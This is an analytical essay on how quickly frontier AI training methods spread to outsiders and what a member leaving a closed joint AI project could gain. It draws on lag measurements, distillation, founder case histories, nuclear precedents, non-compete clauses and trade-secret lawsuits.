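Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before Google DeepMind published it in 2022, but not how long before. A DeepMind employee who brought the rule to either company would then have added nothing, though outsiders unable to afford the training runs needed to find it would still have gained from it. The diffusion lag therefore differs between groups of outsiders. If leading AI companies stayed out of a joint project, they would probably rediscover many of its methods sooner than the developers of open models would.

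In an older case, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little information public. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, suggests that others try much harder once they know a result is possible, as with the first four-minute mile. The academics knew from the start that such a system was possible. They did not fully match AlphaFold 2, however, and the remaining gap may have been the hardest part to close.

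Three cases are too few to average, and the sample is biased because it includes only methods that outsiders eventually learned. A method that one company has used for three years and still keeps secret would not be on the list, so the known cases probably understate how long secrets last.

### From test scores to methods

Capability lags are a poor measure of the diffusion lag. Followers have less compute than leaders, which makes them look further from the leaders' methods than they are. But they also learn in ways other than working out methods, release models more quickly, and do less well outside the tests, all of which make them look closer than they are.

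Training a model for well-known public tests raises its scores more than its general ability. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched models about two months old, whereas CAISI measured a lag of eight months. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

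The mix of tests in an index can also make the lag look shorter, even when nobody trains for them. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about a third of its lag on the ECI. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Chinese developers have concentrated, make up 58 per cent of that index. Kimi K3's successor did better still, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Raschka used another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and found a lag of two months at release.

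**Release delays.** The lag between public releases leaves out the time a leading developer spends using a model privately. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Chinese developers took another 14 months after the release to match it, so the full gap was about 21 months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes another OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition months before its planned release.

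The measured lag can vary a lot with the starting date, as it does for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees had a version by 24 February 2026, selected organizations got access in April, and the public could use the similar Fable 5 in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, a little under five months after the public release but more than eight months after the internal one. The longer figure is more relevant to a joint project, because a departing member's staff would have worked with the internal model.

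Followers delay their releases too. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. But leaders have generally waited longer, partly because they do more safety testing. Buck and Anders think competition has shortened these delays, and that the delays could grow again if one company pulled well ahead.

Through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, a follower can copy much of what the model does without learning how its developers built it. Test scores then converge while the methods remain different, as Buck and Anders also point out. Even after other outsiders had matched the last model, a departing member could still be the only outsider that knew how to build the next one.

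Distilling a model takes little text. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling its models, but it is unknown how much of their progress came from distillation. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a stronger model's answers are less useful when a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

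A follower that knows every method the leader knows can still be behind because it has fewer chips. Suppose it has a tenth of the leader's compute. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold to tenfold a year, the combined improvement is 15- to 50-fold a year. A follower improving at that rate would take seven to ten months to reach the leader's present level, even if it learned each new method on the day the leader first used it.

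Most of the lags in the table are shorter than that. A shortage of chips could therefore produce the whole delay, so the lags alone are not evidence that methods stay secret for months. The followers must be making up for part of the shortage, perhaps by distilling better models or by using a larger share of their compute on their own best model.

DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview, but it would be odd to say that DeepSeek's methods were four months behind. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. If that guess is right, R1 used compute far more efficiently. Some of DeepSeek's methods may have been ahead of OpenAI's, or some of the efficiency may have come from copying.

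### What copying can do for a country with few chips

Ho asks whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference. Chinese developers face this problem. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Ho considers three ways to close the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models.

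Ho does not expect companies with little compute to out-invent those with more. A shortage of chips may push them toward efficient designs, but developing new methods requires large experiments, and richer companies can also pay researchers more. Companies with more chips also gain more from inventions whose benefit depends on scale, such as the transformer.

Copying helps followers more than leaders, but Ho doubts that the advantage is close to tenfold. Leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying does not spare them most of the trial and error.

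Rivals have to piece methods together from papers, products, gossip and the occasional new employee, and then test whether they have understood them. A departing member whose team had pipeline experience from the project could avoid some of the spending that outsiders still need when they copy. Ho's doubts about copying therefore apply less strongly to such a team, though it would still have to train its models on whatever chips it had.

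Distillation is the most promising of the three. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs improved their results on one science test as much as several times more pretraining compute would have, and the saving on a mathematics test was far larger. Ho distrusts figures from single tests and looks for evidence from a wider range. Olmo 3, an open model, used distillation and outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training method. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten.

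Small models also learn less from a larger model's answers. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a competition mathematics test, while its distilled versions scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion weights and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. A country with too few chips to run a large model could not make up for the shortage by collecting more answers.

Taking the three together, Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. Ho also guesses that the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has. On that view, the lags come mostly from differences in compute, and the leaders' secrets may add very little to them.

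That would be less true of a closed joint project. The companies in these comparisons sell access to most of their best models within months of finishing them, so followers can distill the models and see what is possible. Lambert adds that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends. A government project would prevent much of this if it kept its models private and its staff discreet.

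The ten months in which OpenAI kept its reasoning method quiet may be more relevant than the four months that followed. In the head-start model, the advantage grows with the square of the lag, so secrets that take 14 months to spread are worth about 12 times as much to a departing member as secrets that take four.

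## Case histories: what people and countries that left were able to build

The closest precedents for a member's departure are researchers who left one AI company to build models at another, and countries that used what their scientists had learned in another country's nuclear program.

Each departure shows how well people with inside knowledge did, but not how well they would have done without it. People who leave to found AI companies tend to be unusually talented and well funded, so the most useful comparisons are with teams that had similar talent and funding but no inside knowledge.

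### Founders who left to compete

In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. The founders included Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the scaling laws that helped OpenAI plan GPT-3. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, and by December it had trained a model with 52 billion weights, under a third of GPT-3's 175 billion. When Stanford researchers compared 30 language models in 2022, a version of Anthropic's model was among the three most accurate, ahead of the original GPT-3.

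But OpenAI had already published GPT-3's architecture, data mix and main settings. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company with no OpenAI staff among its founders, released a slightly larger model in August 2021, 15 months after the GPT-3 paper, so inside knowledge was not necessary to build a model of that size. AI21's model did worse than Anthropic's in the Stanford comparison, though, despite having more than three times as many weights. Anthropic had given its model further training on human feedback, a method that was also public. Its founders' advantage was probably knowing how to make public methods work.

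Some of what they took with them was wrong, including Kaplan's own rule for balancing model size and data. But if Buck and Anders are right that Anthropic's staff knew the Chinchilla rule before its publication, they didn't keep relying on Kaplan's rule.

Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI's best models. It released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day as the stronger GPT-4. A year later, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's published scores on most standard tests. OpenAI's 2020 methods were far out of date by then, so Anthropic's success depended on its researchers' ability to keep finding and adopting new methods, and on billions of dollars from investors to fund that work.

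Mistral's founders left with knowledge that was even closer to being public. Arthur Mensch had worked on the Chinchilla paper at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's Llama. They founded the company in April 2023 and soon raised €105 million. In September they released a model that, in their own tests, beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size. In December their Mixtral model beat the largest Llama 2 on most tests and roughly matched GPT-3.5.

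The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it started at about the same time as Mistral. The hedge fund High-Flyer, which already owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, founded it in mid-2023. In late November, less than two weeks before Mixtral came out, DeepSeek released a model that also beat the largest Llama 2 on many tests. Its design closely followed Meta's published one. The comparison isn't exact, since Mixtral was cheaper to run and DeepSeek began with more chips. Still, a team without Llama or Chinchilla authors reached a similar level at almost the same time.

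xAI had both experienced recruits and, before long, enormous resources. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Its first model, Grok-1, came out eight months later and beat GPT-3.5 in the company's own tests. Reaching the frontier took until February 2025, when Grok 3 led a popular ranking based on users' votes. By then xAI had raised $12 billion in a single year and built a cluster of more than 100,000 chips. Grok 3 was also one of the two models that the critic of the December 2025 catch-up analysis singled out as inefficient. xAI's experience therefore says more about what compute can buy than about what its recruits remembered.

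| Company | What its people had worked on | Early resources | Time to a competitive model | What was already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-3 and scaling laws | $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022 | About 1 year to rival GPT-3; 3 years to rival GPT-4 | GPT-3's design and training on human feedback |
| Mistral | Llama and Chinchilla | €105 million | 8 months to rival GPT-3.5 | Both papers, and Llama 2's weights |
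| xAI | Models at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | $12 billion in 2024 | 8 months to rival GPT-3.5; 23 months to reach the frontier | Chinchilla and Llama; later, many open models |
| DeepSeek | Mostly research in China | About 10,000 A100 chips | 4 months to rival Llama 2; 18 months to release R1 | Chinchilla and Llama; later, o1 as a product |

### How few insiders DeepSeek had

DeepSeek went on to release R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a 2025 study by Johnston and Zegart at Stanford, traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. It reported that only 24 per cent of them had ties to the United States, and that 63 per cent of those had spent just one year there.

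Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American affiliation. Only 13 had spent five years or more in the United States. The American affiliations include universities, so the number who had worked inside a leading American AI company must be well below 80.

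Among the most important researchers, the 31 who appear on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with American affiliations were also the most cited group, and Johnston and Zegart think they brought American research methods home with them. But while a year at an American university could have taught someone general research skills, such as how to design good experiments, it would have taught them little about a rival's secrets, such as how OpenAI trained o1.

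DeepSeek's success is good evidence that capable outsiders can do without insiders when the leaders sell access to their models, but weaker evidence about what outsiders could do if the leaders kept everything private.

### Meta before and after its hiring campaign

Meta is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. It had plenty of chips, data and money in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 to a poor reception. That summer it hired researchers from its rivals. In a memo, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven recruits, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic (Siegler, *Zuck's Eleven*). One had pioneered OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning, another had led pretraining for Google's Gemini, and a third had worked on inference at Anthropic. Meta could therefore combine knowledge of every main stage of development. Zuckerberg aimed to reach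 the frontier "in the next year or so".

Meta released the first result, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It estimated this reduction from a series of small models. Meta also acknowledged that Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at long autonomous tasks.

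The two models came out a year apart, so some or all of the tenfold gain may reflect progress across the industry rather than the recruits' knowledge. If methods were improving tenfold a year across the industry, as Anson Ho guesses, Meta only kept pace. If they were improving threefold, Meta's gain was more than three times a typical competitor's. Meta also described its methods as significantly more efficient than the leading base models it could compare them with. Those were presumably models with public weights, since rivals don't release the base models behind their closed products.

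Meta's models then improved quickly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an updated Muse Spark still trailed the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on one coding test. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that by early September version 1.3 was third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models. In October, 14 months after the overhaul began, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented two larger models as having reached the frontier.

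Independent results were less favorable. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, more than half of which is based on private questions or answers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, but the more expensive Muse Wonder Full led one of the index's nine tests.

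Meta spent so much on AI that it is hard to tell how much the recruits contributed. Its capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, as Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT. It also paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data company whose chief executive now leads Meta's AI work. But Meta was already spending heavily when Llama 4 disappointed, so money alone was evidently not enough. The recruits probably helped it use its chips much better. Even so, after more than a year of work with people from three leading laboratories, Meta had not caught up with the leaders.

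### Britain after 1946

Britain's atomic program is the nearest historical case to a country leaving a joint project. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, British scientists joined the American effort to build the bomb. Congress ended the exchange with the McMahon Act of August 1946. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the act made communicating "restricted data" punishable by death, and that the term covered civilian as well as military information.

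Nineteen British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed and assembled the bomb. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) describes how the laboratory placed them in its existing groups, mostly to work on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. Six of them led joint groups. One, James Tuck, suggested the shaped explosives, called lenses, that squeeze the core evenly. But the laboratory kept them out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

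William Penney, one of the Los Alamos group, took charge of the British weapon program in 1947. Within weeks he had written a detailed description of the American implosion bomb, divided the work of copying it into tasks, and listed the questions that still needed research. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, his description was about as detailed as the one Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Fuchs was also one of the nineteen visitors, so Britain and the Soviet Union began with much the same knowledge from the same group.

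The British could reconstruct the bomb's design, but they still had to learn how to make the plutonium for it. They began building reactors in September 1947, and the first one started up in October 1950. The extraction plant began operating in February 1952 and produced its first plutonium metal 35 days later. Britain tested its bomb that October, almost six years after deciding to build one and about six months after producing the first metal. It needed some Canadian plutonium to finish the core on time.

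The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the start of its all-out program. It had other spies besides Fuchs, but it was probably faster than Britain mainly because it put far more people and factories to work. France, which had no team at Los Alamos, tested a bomb in February 1960, a little over five years after its government secretly decided to prepare for one. By then more nuclear science was public, and France had already begun planning reactors. Still, Britain's inside knowledge did not give it a noticeably shorter program than France's.

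Reading a bomb design also teaches less than building the bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that bomb-making depends heavily on knowledge that people hold and documents don't capture. In The Independent, they recall that physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the material. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems. Nineteen visitors could not have learned everything the staff had learned, even with access to every group.

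Some of what the British learned soon lost its value. Their largest team, of about 35 people, worked at Berkeley on separating uranium with magnets. The Americans shut down most of their magnetic separation plant soon after the war because another process was cheaper, and Britain also chose other methods for its own production. The implosion design kept its value much longer, and the British used an improved version of it seven years after the first American test.

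While Britain was copying that design, the Americans developed newer ones. Britain's first bomb in service, delivered in November 1953, was probably much like one the Americans had introduced in 1949. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month after Britain's first atomic test, and Britain needed another five years to test a successful thermonuclear design of its own. According to Fakley, when the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways. As a British defense official, he had some reason to stress his country's success, but Britain was clearly able by then to develop its own designs as well as copy American ones.

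### Khan's centrifuges

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took knowledge from a joint project of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. From 1972 Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the project. His employer asked him to translate German technical documents, which gave him access to designs he did not need for his own job. He went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of companies that could supply the parts.

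Pakistan still took until the early 1980s to produce highly enriched uranium. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, derives from one of the designs Khan took, and thousands of IR-1s were still in Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, half a century after he left the Netherlands.

European engineers had greatly improved their own machines in the meantime. Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. An IR-1 produces less than one unit a year, while estimates for the best modern European centrifuges are around 100. A country would need about 6,000 IR-1s to make a bomb's worth in a year, or about 50 modern machines. But with enough space, electricity and time, it can make the same material with the old design.

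A hundredfold improvement over about four decades is roughly 12 per cent a year. At the rates estimated for AI, methods would improve that much in two to four years. Khan's centrifuge drawings also stayed useful because building a bomb is a fixed goal and because the countries with better designs kept them secret. A country with a four-year-old AI recipe could probably download something better, as long as other developers were still publishing.

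Khan's case may also make such a theft look more useful than it is. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy scholar who studied centrifuge programs in twenty countries, has argued that small teams can develop basic centrifuges without foreign help. If so, the drawings saved Pakistan some time, but it could have enriched uranium without them. Khan also took documents, while departing AI staff might have to rely on memory, though memory can be enough. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and after his release in 1956 he reproduced the Soviet design in the United States without his notes.

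### What each side can claim

Supporters of the durability argument can point out that the most successful leavers did not depend on their old recipes staying current. Anthropic's founders left with methods from 2020, one of them mistaken, and six years later their company led the Artificial Analysis index. Britain likewise went from copying an American bomb to developing its own. Both kept a group of people who had done the work before and could go on improving it. On this reading, the age of a departing member's recipes matters much less than whether its staff stay together and have the equipment to continue.

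The argument that inside knowledge goes stale rests on better comparison groups than the argument that it lasts. DeepSeek matched Mistral within months of being founded, and AI21 built a model the size of GPT-3 at about the time Anthropic was getting started. In October 2026, none of the six best models came from Mistral, xAI or Meta, all of which had begun or restarted with people from leading laboratories. DeepSeek, which had far fewer such people, tied for first among models with downloadable weights. If inside knowledge gave a lasting advantage, we would expect the companies that had more of these people to be ahead.

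The sample of leavers is also biased toward companies that survived. Inflection AI and Adept knew how to build models, but this did not help them pay for their next ones. Inflection, whose founders included two former DeepMind leaders, raised more than $1 billion and released a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Adept started with former OpenAI and Google researchers, two of whom had co-written the transformer paper. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team, and Adept said that building its own large models would have required a great deal of fundraising.

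I think these cases suggest that experienced people bring a large benefit and particular AI secrets a small one, at least in an industry that publishes as much as this one did.

The nuclear cases involved much tighter secrecy, and some designs stayed useful for decades, but the technology also improved far more slowly. A closed joint AI project would combine nuclear-level secrecy with the pace of the AI industry, and none of these cases had both. If outsiders kept publishing good methods, a country that left would probably fare much like Mistral, with a quick start but no lasting lead. If outside progress had slowed, the project's secrets could stay valuable for longer, as the centrifuge designs did.

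## What insiders, employers and courts say about how long the knowledge lasts

Nobody can test how Anthropic would have done without what its founders had learned at OpenAI. But people who work at AI companies, or talk to those who do, have some idea of how much insiders know that outsiders don't. Employers reveal their view when they pay departing researchers to stay idle, and judges sometimes have to decide how many months of advantage a secret gives.

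### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

The most direct estimate comes from the Redwood Research post that described OpenAI's early reasoning work. In it, Buck and Anders imagine that Buck, an AI safety researcher, could learn more by either taking a job at a frontier company or looking into a crystal ball that shows everything Buck would otherwise know n months from now. They measure the insiders' lead by the value of n that makes the two options equally useful. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months, and the AI company employees Buck asked gave similar answers. Nobody seems to have done a proper survey, although RAND's expert workshop discussed related questions.

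If outsiders learned every method 2.5 months late, a departing member would have a small head start. On the day it left, it would be 1.26 times as efficient as outsiders if methods improve threefold a year, and 1.6 times as efficient if they improve tenfold.

But Buck was asking about information that helps make AI safe. By that measure, the most valuable inside knowledge is how companies train models to behave well and how they respond to problems. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second, and algorithms and architecture come last. Buck ranks them last partly because open-weight models are not far behind, which suggests that companies have few big secrets. Buck also thinks that none of the publicly known changes in architecture since OpenAI's first GPT model matters for understanding whether AI systems will pursue the goals their developers intended. A method that halved a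 departing member's training costs could therefore have no value by this measure.

Buck is also an unusually well-informed outsider, who talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like important leaks. Scientists in a country shut out of a closed project would hear much less. On the other hand, Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from an outside researcher's to that of the company's chief executive. A departing member's staff would come from several teams and could get closer to the chief executive's knowledge by pooling what they knew.

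An average of 2.5 months can also include a few secrets that last much longer, as OpenAI's reasoning method did. A survey designed for a joint project would ask people who recently changed companies which of their new employer's methods they had not known about, and how much compute each one saved. The answers might change quickly. Buck and Anders expect companies to sell more finished products, such as research assistants, which reveal less than direct access to a model.

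### Secrets worth more than a bigger cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a far higher estimate in 2024. His essay series Situational Awareness predicted that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. The leading American companies had stopped publishing their advances, so he expected them to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. But he did not think they would, and wrote that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

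His figures imply a long diffusion lag. Aschenbrenner assumed that training methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. At that rate, it takes two years of secrets to build up a tenfold advantage and four years to build up a hundredfold one. (He expected other gains on top of this, which would shorten both periods.)

The gap between released models is smaller than that. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American leader's compute, and American secrets multiply that disadvantage by another 10 to 100, for a total gap of 100- to 1,000-fold. If compute and methods together improve 15- to 50-fold a year, as estimated earlier, the Chinese developer would be 14 to 31 months behind. Recent measurements put the lag at three to eight months.

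Aschenbrenner's essays named reinforcement learning as part of the next wave of breakthroughs, without which China would run out of useful training data and get stuck. He was right that it would matter a great deal. But rivals released their own reasoning models within months of o1-preview, so they may have needed little more than a product to study and some research already under way. Aschenbrenner could reply that the secrets leaked, as he warned. A joint project that released nothing could probably have kept the method secret for longer.

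Aschenbrenner pointed to quantitative trading firms as evidence that companies can keep valuable secrets. People in the business had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms stay ahead. The comparison works for secrecy but less well for how long knowledge lasts, because a trading strategy stops making money when enough other people use it, whereas a training method works just as well after everyone has copied it.

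### Last month's notes and a few lines of code

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, treats secrets as something a spy would have to keep stealing. Its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), considers the most useful 10 kilobytes of a company's information from the past month, which is a few pages of text. A company counts as secure against a given attacker if it can be 95 per cent sure of losing no more than a tenth of that text.

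Dean needed some period to compare levels of security, so the choice of a single month doesn't imply that older secrets are worthless. A thief who took the best ideas every month would stay about a month behind, while a departing member would in effect take them only once, and that batch would go out of date.

The forecast put China about six months behind the most advanced American models until early 2027, when its fictional Chinese company steals a model's weights. Six months is within the range researchers have measured since, though they could only test released models. Dean also estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading company had broad access to algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. If that is right, a rule against taking documents home would do little to stop departing employees from taking those insights with them.

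In March 2025, Dario Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was explaining why he wanted the US government to help protect AI companies from Chinese espionage, so he had a reason to choose striking examples. He didn't estimate how long such a secret would last.

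The knowledge need not last long to be worth that much. A method that made training 11 per cent more efficient would save $100 million for a company about to spend $1 billion on training. It would save about $1 million for a departing member with a $10 million training budget. At the fourfold yearly gain that Amodei cites, the industry makes an 11 per cent improvement in four weeks. A few lines of code can therefore be worth $100 million to a company about to start a very large run, but only a month's progress to everyone else.

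Amodei's other remarks that evening suggest competitors can often find such methods themselves. He said that DeepSeek had produced the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies, and that OpenAI had produced the first reasoning models and others, including Anthropic, had then made their own.

### Paying people to stay away

Some of employers' precautions are better evidence than interviews because they cost money. In the best-known example, Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, which stop some AI researchers from joining rivals. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that the clauses often lasted six months for people working on projects such as Gemini and a year for senior researchers. Some spend the time on "garden leave", receiving full pay while they stay out of the industry.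 TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports the complaint that a year is forever in AI.

If a researcher's knowledge went out of date in three months, paying for another three to nine months of leave would protect nothing. In the head-start model, six months of leave removes the whole advantage a rival would gain from hiring the researcher, if rivals trail DeepMind by six months or less. A year's leave makes sense if they trail by more than that, or if senior staff know about plans that DeepMind won't carry out for some time.

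But DeepMind has other reasons for these clauses. A rival that can't hire a talented researcher for a year loses a year of that person's work, even if the researcher knows no secrets. The prospect of a year's wait may also persuade people not to resign.

British courts enforce a non-compete only if it is a reasonable way to protect a legitimate business interest, and they seldom accept more than a year for an employee. DeepMind is based in London, so its longest terms may reflect what its lawyers think a judge would allow. California doesn't enforce non-competes, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can't use them against most of their staff. Ontario banned them for most employees in 2021 but exempted executives, as Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026) explains. The absence of a non-compete in either place therefore isn't evidence that AI knowledge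 goes out of date quickly.

Companies that can't use non-competes rely on confidentiality agreements, which usually have no end date. The one xAI's engineers sign covers nearly everything they learn and binds them during and after their employment. xAI gives up almost nothing by asking for permanent confidentiality, so the clause is weak evidence of how long the secrets last.

### Holding back papers

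DeepMind also delays strategically sensitive papers about generative AI by six months, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The Financial Times first reported this embargo in April 2025. DeepMind introduced it, along with a stricter internal review, to stop competitors from benefiting from its research.

A company that publishes after six months presumably thinks the paper will do it little harm by then. But the six months start only when a paper is ready. DeepMind may already have used the method for months, so the full delay before others learn of it could be closer to a year. Some papers never come out. The Financial Times reported that the review made it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in DeepMind's products, and fear of embarrassment can delay a paper that contains no secrets.

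The embargo may be shorter than DeepMind's managers would like, because researchers want to publish. Nolan cites the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 technical staff at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder says the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Pay, morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed, so the rules may not have driven many people away. Still, a laboratory that delays papers to protect its methods could lose the people who know them. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

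### What a rival's researcher is worth

The prices companies pay for researchers are even harder to interpret. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of the team from his start-up, Character.AI. When Shazeer returned in 2024, he had been away for about three years, and the transformer paper he co-wrote was seven years old.

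Google was probably paying mostly for Shazeer's future work. It can't have paid that much to recover its own old secrets, though it may also have wanted what the team had learned at Character.AI, and the deal gave it a license to the start-up's technology. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed that such offers were common. A year before, Aschenbrenner had warned that a Chinese laboratory could offer that sum to anyone who knew the secrets. For a company spending tens of billions of dollars on chips, $100 million would be worth paying for a recipe that made those chips a few per cent more productive, even for a short time, or for someone who could keep finding such improvements.

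The way companies pay researchers gives some indication of whether they want more than a competitor's current recipe. Much of a researcher's pay comes in shares spread over several years. A company that wanted only the recipe would have no reason to pay for it in yearly installments, because it would be out of date before the second one. This is weak evidence, though, because most technology companies pay all their engineers this way to discourage them from leaving. Meta's recruits had not brought it level with the leaders after more than a year, which also suggests that no single secret they brought was decisive.

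### Trade-secret suits between AI companies

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files three days before he resigned and later admitted it in writing. According to the complaint, the files could save competitors "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort".

In the same complaint, xAI says it went from entering the market to having arguably the world's most advanced model in two years, so files that literally saved a competitor "years" would contain nearly everything the company had achieved. xAI may have meant the combined working time of many engineers. It also had a reason to present the files as useful for a long time, because it had to persuade a court that the loss was serious.

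In a second suit, xAI accused OpenAI itself of poaching its staff and encouraging them to bring secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without allowing xAI to amend it. She held that asking a recruit about past work is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft. Neither ruling required her to decide how long xAI's methods would stay valuable. But the rulings show that under American law a company can do little about what its former staff remember, unless it can point to stolen files or other misconduct.

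Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that OpenAI and two former Apple employees had used Apple's secrets to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware. Apple is asking for both temporary and permanent injunctions, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes. Part of the complaint concerns OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees. That hiring is legal in California, as the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), though taking confidential documents is not. In October, OpenAI filed its own claim, alleging that an employee had shown Apple's leaders 1,000 files on an unreleased product. Apple said there was no evidence for this, according to Canadian HR Reporter. Apple's suit is about devices, which take years to design and manufacture, so even a final ruling might have little bearing on training methods.

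Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the increase in suits to fierce competition for engineers and to the limited protection that other intellectual property gives AI technology. A suit can also discourage the next engineer from joining a rival, whatever happens in court. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that secrets are lasting longer.

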